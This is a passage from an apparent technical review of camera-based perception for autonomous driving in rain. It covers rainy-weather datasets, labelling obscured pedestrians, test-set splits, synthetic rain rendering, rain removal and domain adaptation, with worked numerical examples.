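Other teams deliberately collected data in bad weather. ACDC contains street images from Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with every pixel labelled. DAWN is the small collection of traffic photographs on which Taylor's team tested its cut-offs. Boreas comes from a University of Toronto research car that drove one route repeatedly over a year. K-Radar pairs a camera and lidar with 4D radar, which measures height and speed as well as distance and direction. *RAF* (2026) uses K-Radar to test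 a combination of sensors.

Only a few datasets include a rain rate. Researchers collected the *SMART-Rain Dataset* in Singapore by driving a car with a rain sensor on board. In *RainSense*, Xia (2025) placed a dummy at various distances at nine campus intersections and measured natural rain beside it. Jiang and colleagues recorded SensorRainfall on the Virginia track.

| Dataset | Size | Share in rain | Sensors | Weather label | Rain rate measured? |
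|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 100,000 images | About 10% of the daytime images that Brophy's team used | Dashcam | One of six types | No |
| ACDC | 4,006 images | 25% | Camera | Fog, night, rain or snow | No |
| DAWN | About 1,000 images | About 19% | Camera | Fog, rain, snow or sand | No |
| Boreas | 44 drives, over 350 km | Some of the drives | Camera, lidar, radar | Conditions on each drive | No |
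| K-Radar | About 35,000 frames in 58 sequences | Some of the sequences | Camera, lidar, 4D radar | Type of weather | No |
| SMART-Rain | 40.6 hours, 5,000 labelled images | 78% of the hours | Cameras, lidar | Light, moderate or heavy rain | Yes, on the car |
| RainSense | 728 recordings of 10 seconds | 80% | Camera, lidar, 4D radar | Four levels of rain | Yes, beside the road |
| SensorRainfall | 1,231 images | Three of its four conditions | Camera | Artificial rain, by time of day | Yes, but the published rates conflict |

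The datasets with measured rain are small or narrow. RainSense contains 98 recordings in heavy rain and 67 in torrential rain, which together last less than half an hour. They show a single dummy, so they are good for measuring how its detection declines but nearly useless for training a network to recognize pedestrians in rain. Even in Singapore, where the SMART-Rain team made 29 trips to record rain, only 3.6 of the 31.8 hours of rain they recorded were heavy.

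Researchers can make heavy rain on a test track, but only over a short distance. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes recordings made with mobile sprinklers at the CARISSMA track in Germany. The rain covered 112 m at a setting of 10 mm/h, 56 m at 25 mm/h and 28 m at 50 mm/h. Rain at 50 mm/h removes about 11% of the light from an object over 28 m and 35% over 100 m, according to the haze formula given earlier. But the recordings include measurements of drop size, wind and visibility, which road datasets rarely have.

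### Why "rainy" is too coarse a label

A developer who asks for 1,000 more "rainy" clips may get very few that help. If the clips came at random from Singapore's rainy hours, only about 110 would show heavy rain. The rest would show light or moderate rain, in which detectors may already do well, since Brophy's team found almost no loss in performance on BDD100K.

The word "rain" covers drizzle, downpours, wet roads and wet lenses, which degrade the image in different ways. A network that fails because of drops on the lens needs to be trained on more examples of those drops, and a hundred hours of footage recorded through a well-wiped windshield would not provide them.

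In K-Radar, the weather label can be a poor guide to how much the camera could see. *RAF* re-sorts the dataset's 58 sequences by visibility in the camera images. In 21 the view was entirely clear, in 28 some images had both blocked and visible regions, and in 9 the weather covered the whole image and no objects were visible. *DinoRADE* (2026), which also combines camera and radar, estimates that 7,500 frames are partly blocked, 4,800 heavily blocked and 4,900 completely blocked. Together these make up about half the dataset, and the causes include fog, sleet and snow as well as rain.

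Finer labels would describe the air, the glass and the road separately. Ouattara and colleagues have released 503,875 images annotated with 12 attributes that come close to this, but the intensity levels are only low, medium and high. Ideally, a label for driving data would also include the rain rate, the time since the last wiper stroke and the state of each camera's glass. The glass would be labelled for each camera because a car with eight cameras can have seven clear views and one useless one.

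### Putting a number on the rain

The usual rain gauge, a tipping-bucket gauge, is too slow for short clips. A funnel fills one of two small buckets on a seesaw, which tips when the bucket is full. If each tip represents 0.2 mm, the gauge tips once every four minutes at 3 mm/h, so most 20-second clips would contain no reading. A laser disdrometer detects individual drops, so it follows changes in rainfall much faster. *Is it Raining Outside?* (2019) used both instruments alongside 215 hours of surveillance video from two traffic crossings in Aalborg, Denmark.

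Disdrometers also have errors. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) used one with an advertised accuracy of 5%, but cites a report that similar laser instruments read 19% to 37% too high. With that error, rain at 8 mm/h would register as 9.5 to 11 mm/h, and some moderate rain would be labelled "heavy". RainSense also used a laser disdrometer, so its recordings near the boundary between two intensity bands could be mislabelled.

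A rain sensor mounted on the car measures rain at the car's location, which matters because a storm can drench one street and miss the next. However, its readings depend on the car's speed, so a dataset that relies on one should record the speed with every reading and whether the reading was corrected for it.

### Choosing routes and seasons

A team collecting driving data in rain has to watch the forecast and have a car and crew ready. It also has to avoid recording rain in one kind of place and dry weather in another. If all the rainy clips show a motorway and all the dry ones show a campus, a network could learn to associate rain with motorways, and a comparison of the two groups would not separate the effects of weather from those of traffic.

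*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a dataset built to prevent this. The team drove a car with five cameras on four kinds of route (campus, highway, residential and rural) in each of six conditions: fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. One more recording, made on campus in good light, brings the total to 25 scenarios.

The grid treats weather and light as alternatives, so it has no scenario for a rainy night, although detectors on the Virginia track did far worse on rainy nights than on rainy days. Covering every combination of three kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four routes would take 36 scenarios, and more if drizzle and downpours were counted separately. A team with a limited budget would probably do better to drive the dangerous combinations several times than to drive every combination once.

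### Finding clips in fleet logs

A company with cars already on the road can search their data for rain instead of sending cars out to find it. The simplest sign of rain is wiper use. *Vehicles as sensors* (2018) compared wiper readings from cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with weather radar, 21 personal weather stations that reported about every five minutes, and dashcam footage, which people checked for drops striking the windshield. The wiper data had a separate code for the washer, so cleaning insects off the windshield could be distinguished from rain.

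Suppose a filter searches a million clips, 5,000 of which show heavy rain, and keeps those in which the wipers run at full speed. If that happens in 80% of the heavy-rain clips and 1% of the others, the filter keeps 4,000 clips with heavy rain and 9,950 without. Heavy rain then makes up 29% of the selection, compared with 0.5% of the original clips. Checking each clip's location against weather radar would remove many of the clips without heavy rain, but also some heavy-rain clips where the radar missed a small storm.

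The filter greatly reduces labelling, but it cannot find hazards that the cars never recorded. Those 4,000 clips contain, on average, 0.4 examples of the child running out. To collect 100 examples with this filter, the cars would have to search 250 million clips, mostly on board. The cars also need a sign of the hazard itself, such as hard braking or a driver taking over from the system.

Searching for clips in which the current detector reported a pedestrian is risky, because the search leaves out the pedestrians the detector missed. A better approach is for the car to save clips with signs of a missed detection, such as radar tracking something that the camera doesn't report, or a pedestrian first detected at 15 m who should have been visible at 60 m. The developer should also keep a small random sample, because a collection made up of failures can't be used to estimate how often failures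 happen.

### Matching rainy and clear views of one place

Filming the same street in rain and in dry weather lets a team compare the two conditions with the buildings, signs and lane markings held constant. Every bad-weather image in ACDC comes with a clear-weather image of the same scene. The SMART-Degradation dataset from SMART-Rain similarly pairs lidar scans taken in rain with clear-weather scans from the same locations.

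Images of the same place from two drives never match exactly. If the car drives 1 m farther to the left on the second visit, an object 100 m away shifts by 10 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and an object 10 m away shifts by 100. Software has to align the images using fixed landmarks before anyone can compare details. Parked cars will have moved, and there will be different pedestrians. Brophy's team adds that changing light prevents an ideal pair even when nothing in the scene moves.

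Matched views are therefore best suited to things that do not move. They can show that a lane marking was present even though the wet road hid it, but not that a pedestrian was present.

### Labelling what people can barely see

Rain makes objects hard to see for the annotators who draw the bounding boxes, much as it does for the detector. If annotators leave out every object that is hard to see, the network learns to ignore such objects, and failing to detect them does not count as a miss in testing.

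Neighbouring frames are the most accessible aid for labelling objects that rain obscures. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary pedestrian who is plainly visible at 30 m. Two seconds earlier, the car was 70 m away. Since the car has recorded its own movement, software can place the pedestrian's box in the earlier frame, where the person is 25 pixels tall and 7 pixels wide and may look like part of a smear.

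Lidar can measure a pedestrian's position directly, but its clock must be closely synchronised with the camera's. If the car is turning at 10° per second and the two clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, the camera's direction is off by half a degree. That moves the label box almost 9 pixels sideways, more than the pedestrian's width at 70 m, so it lands on empty background. Lidar also registers raindrops as points, which should be removed before a faint cluster is labelled as a person. REHEARSE-3D is meant to help researchers do this.

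Radar still works when the camera shows nothing. In *RADIATE* (2020), a dataset recorded over a year with radar, lidar and a stereo camera, raindrops could seriously blur the images even though the camera had a waterproof housing. Radar is less useful for detecting pedestrians, however, because they reflect it weakly.

Not every object found by another sensor should become a training example for the camera. In the 4,900 K-Radar frames where the weather blocked the whole image, the pixels contain no trace of the cars ahead. A camera detector trained to output boxes for those cars can only guess from context and may learn to report cars that do not exist. *DinoRADE* suggests that blocked images probably contributed to the disappointing results of camera-based methods on this dataset.

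A sensible label records both the object and which sensors could detect it. Developers can then leave objects the camera could not see out of its training but still count them in safety tests, where an undetected pedestrian is a miss even if the software could not have done better. Two later versions of K-Radar partly do this by adding information on which objects its radar and lidar could physically see from where they were mounted.

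Software can also do much of the labelling. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* uses a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, to label images automatically, and then trains standard detectors on those labels. This makes it practical to label far more rainy images. But if the foundation model misses faint pedestrians, they will also be missing from the labels used to train the detectors, and only labels that people have checked against other evidence will reveal the problem.

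### Checking for missing labels

Missing boxes distort testing as well as training. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes and 80 match a label, giving a precision of 80%. If 12 of the other 20 surround real people whom the labellers overlooked, the true precision is 92%. A developer comparing two detectors could reject the one that finds more faint pedestrians, because correct detections of unlabelled people are counted as false alarms.

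*DinoRADE* reports that some of its detector's false alarms on the K-Radar dataset were correct detections of objects that had no label, even though version 2.0 of the dataset had already added many missing boxes through an automated process based on lidar and camera data. Reviewing the most confident false alarms by hand takes little work, but it finds only objects that at least one detector has picked up. To find the others, two people can label the same clips independently, one with the lidar data and one without.

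### Holding out a test set

Two frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If a developer splits frames at random into training and test sets, the network trains on scenes that are also in the test set, and its score measures how well it has memorised them. Splitting by clip is better, but the same street, or the same storm with the same pattern of dirt on the lens, can still appear in both sets. If all nine RainSense intersections appear in both sets, the test would mostly measure whether the network recognises them.

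A strict split tests the network only on places and storms that are both absent from its training data, which leaves many recordings unused. If ten streets are each filmed in the same ten storms, and two streets and two storms are held out for testing, training can use 64 of the 100 recordings and the test gets 4. The other 32 pair a training street with a test storm or a test street with a training storm, so they belong in neither set.

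The number of storms also limits how precisely a test can measure anything. If a detector finds 80% of 500 pedestrians and each result is independent, the 95% margin is about ±3.5 percentage points. Pedestrians in one storm share its light, rain rate and wet glass, so their results tend to agree. The effective number of pedestrians is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the total, m is the number per storm and ρ is the correlation between results within a storm. With 50 pedestrians in each of ten storms and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 are worth about 85, and the margin grows to ±8.5 points. Filming another 500 people in the same ten storms would barely reduce it. Ten more storms would.

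### What more real rain is worth

To measure the value of real rainy data, a team would train the same detector several times with different numbers of rainy images, such as 0, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, keep the total number of images constant, and test each version in rain and in clear weather. In the tests described earlier, the researchers did not change the detectors' training data, so the results show how much accuracy detectors lose in rain but not how many rainy images it would take to regain it.

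The BDD100K results suggest that there may be little performance to regain in light rain. There is more room for improvement in heavy rain. Better training data could partly explain why the driver-assistance camera on the Virginia track lost much less range than the other cameras, but so could the camera itself or the design of its detector.

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* goes further than those tests by retraining standard detectors on real bad-weather images. However, rain is only one of its six conditions, and the images come from a new car with new cameras, so an improvement in the rain scenarios could come partly from adapting to the cameras. To separate the effect of the rain images from that of the new cameras, the detectors would also need retraining on an equal number of dry images from the same car.

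Retraining a detector to work better in rain can make it less accurate in other conditions. For example, retraining might raise recall by 10 percentage points in heavy rain and lower it by 0.1 points everywhere else. If 500 of every 100,000 objects appear in heavy rain, the detector would find 50 more of those but miss about 100 more of the rest. The car would then be safer only if a miss in heavy rain is at least twice as dangerous as a miss elsewhere. That may well be true on a wet road, but a developer who tests only in rain would not notice the loss in other conditions. Including plenty of dry-weather images in the retraining data should keep that loss small.

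### The Michigan study of near-misses

Training on near-misses is another way to deal with the rarity of failures, and in July 2026 the University of Michigan announced a result from this approach. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, developers usually find a failure and train on variations of it in simulation. Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test facility, describes a "seesaw problem" in which another side of the same problem, or an entirely new one, appears after the training.

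Liu's team trained on near-misses as well as crashes. Liu says near-misses happen a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, so they supply many more examples. Unlike crashes, they also include a manoeuvre that worked. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* adds that the method generates these situations in simulation and prioritises them over routine driving. The team tested the result on Mcity's track and reported a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance.

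None of the university's announcements, including Mcity's *Self-driving cars* (2026), defines the 90% figure. It could mean that crashes in a set of test situations fell from 10 to 1 or that a safety score rose from 50 to 95, which are very different results. The announcements also omit how many situations the team tested and how the comparison vehicle was trained, and a photo caption gives the figure as "up to 90%". The figure should not be read as a forecast of 90% fewer crashes on the road. A separate figure of 99.9% refers to the group's earlier work, which reduced the miles needed for testing.

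The announcements describe training for the algorithms that control how a car moves. They do not mention detecting objects in camera images, or rain or any other weather. The study therefore supports the general idea of choosing informative events over routine miles, but it does not show whether near-misses in rain would help a camera-based system.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes a similar case for software that predicts crashes, and warns that simulations often omit essential details of the real world. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a car that detected an obstacle at 45 m stopped just short of it on a dry road but hit it on a wet one. A simulator that left out the loss of grip in rain would record a near-miss in both cases, and so reward braking that leads to a crash on a real wet road.

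## Training with synthetic rain, and removing rain from images

Developers who cannot record enough hazards in heavy rain can add synthetic rain to images taken in clear weather. The boxes drawn around objects in a clear image still fit its rainy copy, so an image of a child running into the road on a dry day can become a heavy-rain example without being labelled again. Developers can also remove rain from the camera's images before detection, or use unlabelled images to adjust the detector to new weather.

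None of the studies below compares its method with the same model trained on labelled images of real rain. They show how much each method improves on clear-weather training, but not how close it comes to the results of training on real rain.

### How much synthetic rain to mix in

With a mixture of clear and synthetic images, training adjusts the network's internal parameters, θ, to minimise

total error = (1 − w) · E_clear(θ) + w · E_synthetic(θ)

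Each E is the average error over one set of images, counting missed objects, false boxes and badly placed boxes. Developers usually set the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, by choosing what fraction of the training images are synthetic. If 9% are synthetic, w is 0.09.

Raising w can make the network more accurate in synthetic rain but less accurate in clear weather. The formula does not include real rain, so the network improves in real rain only as far as the synthetic rain resembles it. With a high w, the network may learn quirks of the program that draws the rain, such as streaks that always have the same shade of grey. Developers therefore need some real rainy images to choose w, even if they have too few to train on.

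The order of training matters too. Tremblay and colleagues found that training from scratch on heavy or random rain failed. They had to start with a network trained on clear-weather images, then add rain at 25, 50 and finally 100 mm/h.

### Rendering rain onto clear images

The physical renderer built by Tremblay's team adds rain to a clear photograph, using the distance to each point in it, the camera's settings, the car's speed and a rain rate. It simulates falling drops, draws those that cover at least a pixel as streaks, and turns the rest into haze that thickens with distance. Rendering doesn't move any objects, so the photograph's labels stay correct. At 100 mm/h, one image takes about 125 seconds on a single processor core. A million images would take about four years on one core, or a day and a half on 1,000 cores.

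Synthetic rain images typically fail by showing a downpour over a dry road. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, try to fix this with a program called CascadeRS, which uses a map of the ground pixels. It lays a blurred mirror image of the scene over the ground, adds puddles with random outlines, adds fog, and then draws rain streaks in ten layers at different distances.

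CascadeRS approximates reflections by flipping the whole picture about one horizontal line. If the road is visible all the way to the horizon, the reflection leaves out everything lower than the camera, including the tail lights of the car ahead. CascadeRS also omits drops on the lens. Wang and colleagues used their 3D rain renderer, GSRAIN, only for testing.

Tremblay's team retrained YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector, on 1,000 images with rendered rain and tested it on 609 real rainy images from nuScenes. The table gives the detector's mean average precision and the share of the precision lost in rain that each method recovered. It also includes image translation and rain removal, which the team tested on the same images.

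| Method | Clear | Real rain | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 16.3% | – |
| Training on rendered rain | 33.5% | 19.7% | 21% |
| Training on translated images | 32.3% | 18.1% | 11% |
| Training on translated images with rendered rain added | 30.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| Removing rain before detection | 32.6% | 18.3% | 12% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the unmodified detector 24.7% in clear weather and 11.1% in rain, without explaining the difference.)

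Training on rendered rain recovered about a fifth of the loss, but the reason is unclear. The real test images were dark and showed blurred drops on the lens but no falling rain, so recognising streaks cannot have helped the detector much. The 1,000 images used for retraining also came from scenes that were not in the unmodified detector's training data, and the retrained detector's score rose in clear weather too. Retraining on the same images without rain would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra data.

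*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), an earlier paper on the same approach, reports that training a detector on rain rendered onto images from other datasets raised its score on real nuScenes rain by 14.9% in relative terms. Extra nuScenes images therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though extra training still might.

Tremblay's team could have trained a baseline on real rain. It had another 5,419 rainy images from nuScenes, which includes labelled objects, but used them only to train its image translator.

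Tijink and colleagues measured the effect of wet surfaces by retraining networks on Cityscapes, a set of labelled street images, with 9% of the images replaced by rainy versions. They then tested the networks on images of real rain from ACDC. For SegFormer, which assigns a type to every pixel, the average IoU over all types stayed at about 0.43, but the average weighted by how many pixels each type covers rose from 0.78 to 0.81. The weighted average for a second network, GCNet, rose from 0.72 to 0.80.

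Most of the difference between the two averages comes from roads and pavements. With 30% synthetic images, SegFormer's IoU rose by 0.10 for roads and 0.13 for pavements, and GCNet's rose by 0.19 and 0.23. Scores fell mainly for rarer objects, such as buses and bicycles, which would make this a poor trade for a car that can already locate the road.

The same images did not clearly improve object detection. Tijink and colleagues retrained the DINO Teacher detector on several mixtures, one of which added a rainy copy of the whole training set. The differences on real rain were small and inconsistent. They point out that the detector detects only road users, while the gains in the other test were mostly for the ground. They suggest training on heavier synthetic rain, but have not shown that this works.

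### Translating clear images into rainy ones

An image-translation model learns what rain looks like from photographs, without a hand-written physical model. It needs a set of clear-weather images and a set of rainy ones, which can show different streets and need no labels.

Tremblay's team used CycleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, turns a clear image into a rainy one. A second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generated images from real rainy photographs, and training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator could earn this reward with a rainy image of a different street, so CycleGAN also trains a network to turn the rainy image back into a clear one and penalises any difference from the original.

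A translated image may no longer match its labels. CycleGAN worked on images shrunk to 448 by 256 pixels. A pedestrian 25 pixels tall and 7 wide in a 1,600-pixel-wide photograph would shrink to 7 by 2, and the translator could erase the person with almost no increase in its training loss. The label's box would remain, and the detector would learn to detect people where there are none. Developers could run a good detector on the images before and after translation and discard the boxes it loses. But this would also discard the boxes of people who are hard to see but still there, which are the examples developers most need.

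Other errors are easier to spot. One translated image showed the reflection of a pole that did not exist. Others were blurred all over because the rainy photographs had drops on the lens, and the translator, CycleGAN, could not separate the drops from the scene. It also gives no control over the rain rate. Tijink and colleagues had to discard some images from a newer translator, TPSeNCE, because it had put puddles in the wrong places.

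Hnewa and Radha tested translation on real rain from BDD100K, after removing images that someone had wrongly labelled as rainy. They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on clear images translated into rain. Mean average precision hardly moved, from 39.0% to 39.1% for Faster R-CNN and from 49.4% to 49.5% for YOLOv3. In clear weather, the detectors scored 44.5% and 52.6%. (These figures put YOLOv3's loss in rain at 3.2 percentage points, a little more than the 2% given earlier.)

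Scores for some object classes changed more than the averages, in both directions. YOLOv3's score for pedestrians rose from 32.1% to 34.2%, recovering about 40% of the loss caused by rain, but its score for traffic signs fell from 50.3% to 48.4%. Faster R-CNN got worse at detecting traffic lights. Hnewa and Radha note that small objects like these are hard to detect even in clear weather.

### Simple distortions and a real car

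Synthetic training images may not have to look much like rain. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected 72 ways of distorting camera images or lidar data. The camera distortions include raindrops, snow and glare, but also noise, blur and zigzag patterns.

Researchers tested two driving systems on a Volkswagen Passat, one that used lidar and one that used an end-to-end network to steer from camera images. The camera network had been trained on 150 drives along a 450 m public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. In the tests, the car drove on the same street at a fixed 20 km/h.

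The study involved more than 740 test runs and over 48 hours of driving. The team distorted recorded data in 298 runs and used another 298 to check whether the distortions ran fast enough on the car's hardware. In 119 runs, it distorted live sensor data while the car drove. The remaining 30 tested retraining.

The synthetic rain took 40 milliseconds per image on average and up to 138, too slow for live driving, where the limit was 33. For the distortions that ran live, steering errors on recorded images poorly predicted failures on the road. The rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. None of the five worst cases on recorded images were among the five worst on the road.

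For the retraining test, the team added one distorted copy of each training image, choosing the type and severity of distortion at random. In the earlier formula, w was about 0.5. The original and fine-tuned networks then each drove the full street three times in every condition, with real raindrops, mud on the windshield, glare and wet ground. Cross-track error is the car's sideways distance from the area covered by three reference drives, presumably in metres. Jitter measures how abruptly the steering command changes between frames. Each pair of values gives the original network first.

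| Condition | Runs completed | Average cross-track error | Average jitter | Highest jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3, 3 | 1.18, 1.02 | 0.64, 0.44 | 26.8, 24.9 |
| Wet ground | 1, 3 | 1.84, 1.21 | 0.45, 0.29 | 13.9, 12.3 |
| Raindrops | 0, 3 | 1.74, 1.47 | 0.53, 0.36 | 18.5, 19.6 |
| Mud | 0, 3 | 1.78, 1.34 | 0.27, 0.38 | 11.4, 19.4 |
| Glare | 0, 3 | 2.08, 1.12 | 0.51, 0.36 | 18.6, 21.1 |

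The fine-tuned network completed all 12 runs in difficult conditions, while the original completed one. With raindrops, the original got 35% to 61% of the way before it hit something or steered too sharply. This is the strongest evidence in this section that synthetic distortions can help a real car, because the runs tested whether the car stayed on course.

After fine-tuning, the average jitter was higher in mud, and the maximum jitter was higher with raindrops, mud and glare. Lambertenghi and colleagues interpret these peaks as brief corrections. With raindrops, the fine-tuned network's cross-track error was still 44% larger than in normal conditions.

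Twelve runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, and they cover only 5.4 km of the street on which the network was trained. The season and the parked cars differed from those in the training data, but the curves were the same. The paper does not give a rain rate for the raindrops. The network only steered, at a fixed low speed, so the results do not show whether such training would help a car detect a pedestrian and brake.

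### Testing for a domain gap

The same study illustrates the domain gap between synthetic and real rain. At the highest severity, the original network completed its route with synthetic raindrops on the live images but failed every time with real raindrops. The comparison is not exact, because the tests with synthetic drops used a shorter part of the street. Still, a developer who had tested only with synthetic drops would have concluded that the network could handle raindrops at this severity.

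The most direct test for a domain gap is to train one copy of a detector on synthetic rainy images and another on the same number of real ones, then test both on other real rainy images. Suppose a detector trained only on clear images finds 60% of pedestrians in real rain, the copy trained on synthetic rain finds 66%, and the copy trained on real rain finds 75%. Training on synthetic rain then gives 6 of the 15 percentage points gained by training on real rain, or 40% of the improvement.

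Developers can also test synthetic rain without retraining, by running an existing network on real and synthetic rain and comparing how much accuracy it loses on each. In a test by Tijink and colleagues, SegFormer's scores on CascadeRS images largely overlapped with its scores on real rain from ACDC, but two other networks lost more accuracy on the CascadeRS images. All the networks did much worse on images from the 2019 physical renderer than on real rain. On images from two other programs, Cityscapes-Rain and TPSeNCE, their scores stayed close to their clear-weather scores. Similar losses on real and synthetic rain are only weak evidence of realism, because a network may fail on wet roads in one set of images and on streaks in the other.

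The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the images themselves. A network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and FID measures how differently those numbers are distributed in the two sets. For a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, it would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The full version of the measure also accounts for how the numbers vary together. A lower value means the sets of images are more alike. Tijink and colleagues compared synthetic images with two collections of real rain images, ACDC and RID.

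| Program | FID to ACDC | FID to RID |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 physical renderer | 201 | 167 |
| Cityscapes-Rain | 151 | 148 |
| TPSeNCE | 112 | 114 |
| CascadeRS | 123 | 98 |

Measured by FID, CascadeRS's images are closest to RID and TPSeNCE's are closest to ACDC, probably because many ACDC images have drops on the lens, which CascadeRS does not render. FID is also affected by differences in streets and cameras unrelated to rain. ACDC includes clear images of the same places, and the FID between these and clear Cityscapes images would show how much of the distance to expect without any rain.

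People's ratings of how real the images look are a poor substitute for these tests. Volunteers in the Tremblay team's study rated realism on a scale from 0 to 1, giving real photographs 0.77, translated images 0.68 and rendered images 0.44. Yet the detector trained on rendered rain did better in real rain than the one trained on translated images.

### Removing rain before detection

A rain-removal network estimates what a rainy image would look like without rain, then passes the result to a detector that needs no retraining. The network learns from pairs of rainy and clean images. Since nobody can photograph the same moving traffic both wet and dry, many training sets, such as those listed in *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (2025), consist of clean photographs with computer-drawn streaks added. *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models* (2025) notes that these networks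 can struggle significantly with streaks drawn by a different program from the one used for the training images, even when the two kinds look alike to people.

The typical failure is that the network smooths away the edges of objects along with the rain. The usual measure of picture quality barely registers this. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared error)

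where the error is the difference in brightness from the clean image, on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose rain removal halves the mean squared error of a 1,920 by 1,080 image from 100 to 50. The PSNR rises from 28.1 to 31.1. If the network also erases a pedestrian of 25 by 7 pixels, changing each of those pixels by 60 levels, the mean squared error rises by only 0.3 and the PSNR falls by less than 0.03. The picture is cleaner by this measure, but the detector can no longer find the pedestrian.

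On real rain, Hnewa and Radha found that all three rain-removal networks they tried made detection worse on average.

| Images given to the detector | Faster R-CNN, all objects | Faster R-CNN, pedestrians | YOLOv3, all objects | YOLOv3, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 44.5% | 41.0% | 52.6% | 37.1% |
| Rain, untreated | 39.0% | 32.6% | 49.4% | 32.1% |
| Rain removed by DDN | 37.8% | 28.6% | 47.9% | 29.9% |
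| Rain removed by DeRaindrop | 36.3% | 29.3% | 46.7% | 30.2% |
| Rain removed by PReNet | 34.3% | 24.4% | 44.4% | 27.4% |

Using PReNet to remove rain from the images lowered Faster R-CNN's score for pedestrians by another 8 points, about as much as the rain itself had. DeRaindrop did no better overall than DDN, although it was designed specifically to remove drops from the image.

Tremblay's team did better, recovering 12% of the loss in detection. One likely reason is that the team first retrained its removal network on synthetic rain added to nuScenes images, whereas Hnewa and Radha used their three networks as published. Rain removal also reduced the error in estimating distance in real rain from 3.53% to 3.09%, more than any of the retraining methods did. But the error in clear weather fell too, from 2.96% to 2.25%, so the network must have done something besides remove rain.

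Seferian and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain*, measured how removing rain from images affects steering. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because it can replay the same drive in clear weather and in rain. They had to modify its rain, which looked too thick and dark. They trained their rain-removal network on 16,000 pairs of images from five simulated towns and tested it in a town it had not seen. They then gave the images to PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle, and compared its output with the recorded angles on a motorway with gentle bends.

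| Images given to PilotNet | Average steering error |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.356° |
| Light rain | 0.561° |
| Heavy rain | 1.204° |
| Rain removed | 0.508° |

In heavy rain, PilotNet tended to keep going straight on curves, with errors of up to about 10°. Seferian and Yang do not say whether the last row started from heavy or light rain. Their network removed 82% of the added error if the rain was heavy, but only 26% if it was light.

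The network also learned to turn grey scenes into sunny ones, so some of the benefit may come from restoring the lighting. Seferian and Yang mention that parts of tall buildings went missing in the cleaned images. Their simulated roads had no other moving vehicles, so the test cannot show whether the network would preserve a car ahead. They did not simulate spray or drops on the windshield, test in real rain, or measure object detection.

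### Adapting a detector with unlabelled rain

Domain adaptation uses real rain in training without requiring anyone to label it. Hnewa and Radha tried a version of Faster R-CNN that learns from labelled clear images and unlabelled rainy ones. The detector's early layers turn each image into features, and an added classifier tries to tell from the features whether the image was clear or rainy. The classifier trains to reduce its own error, E_domain, while the early layers train to minimise

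E_detection − λ · E_domain

Because of the minus sign, training favors features that make the classifier less accurate. If clear and rainy images produce similar features, a detector trained on labeled clear images should also work in rain. A larger λ makes the features more similar but leaves less freedom to make them useful for detection.

The typical failure comes from differences between the rainy and clear-weather images that are unrelated to weather. If the rainy images contain fewer pedestrians, for example, the network can make the two sets look alike by suppressing the features that reveal pedestrians. Collecting both sets on the same routes reduces this risk.

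On real rain, adaptation raised Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 39.0% to 39.2%, recovering only 4% of the accuracy lost to rain. Average precision for pedestrians again rose more, from 32.6% to 34.9%, but for traffic lights it fell from 20.5% to 19.2%. Both detectors in the study are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

### Adapting while driving

A network that keeps learning on the road could respond to weather its developers did not foresee. It has no labels there, so it needs some other sign that it is making mistakes. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, combine two such signs in one objective:

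uncertainty + λ · (predicted position − actual position)²

Uncertainty here means the entropy of a confidence score, which is highest when the score is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. The second term measures the squared error in an earlier plan. If the network predicted that the car would now be 5.0 m farther on and the car has moved 4.2 m, the squared error is 0.64.

For each new frame, the software calculates a small change to the model's parameters that would reduce the objective. It adjusts only about 30,000 of the 132 million parameters in UniAD, the research system that Wang's team tested, and limits how far they can move from their recent average. It keeps the change only if doing so reduces the position error.

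Adapting the detector only to reduce uncertainty is risky because it could suppress detections of real pedestrians. If a faint pedestrian's score drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the output counts as more certain, but the detector is more likely to miss the person. The position check is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if the pedestrian affected the car's path.

Fang and colleagues tested six driving systems on nuScenes recordings with severe simulated fog and snow, but not rain, so these results are evidence about adaptation in general. The table shows UniAD's average error in planned position and the share of its plans that would have caused a collision.

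| Condition | Position error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.94 m | 0.29% |
| Fog | 1.03 m | 0.32% |
| Fog, adapted | 1.00 m | 0.31% |
| Snow | 1.18 m | 0.97% |
| Snow, adapted | 1.13 m | 0.84% |

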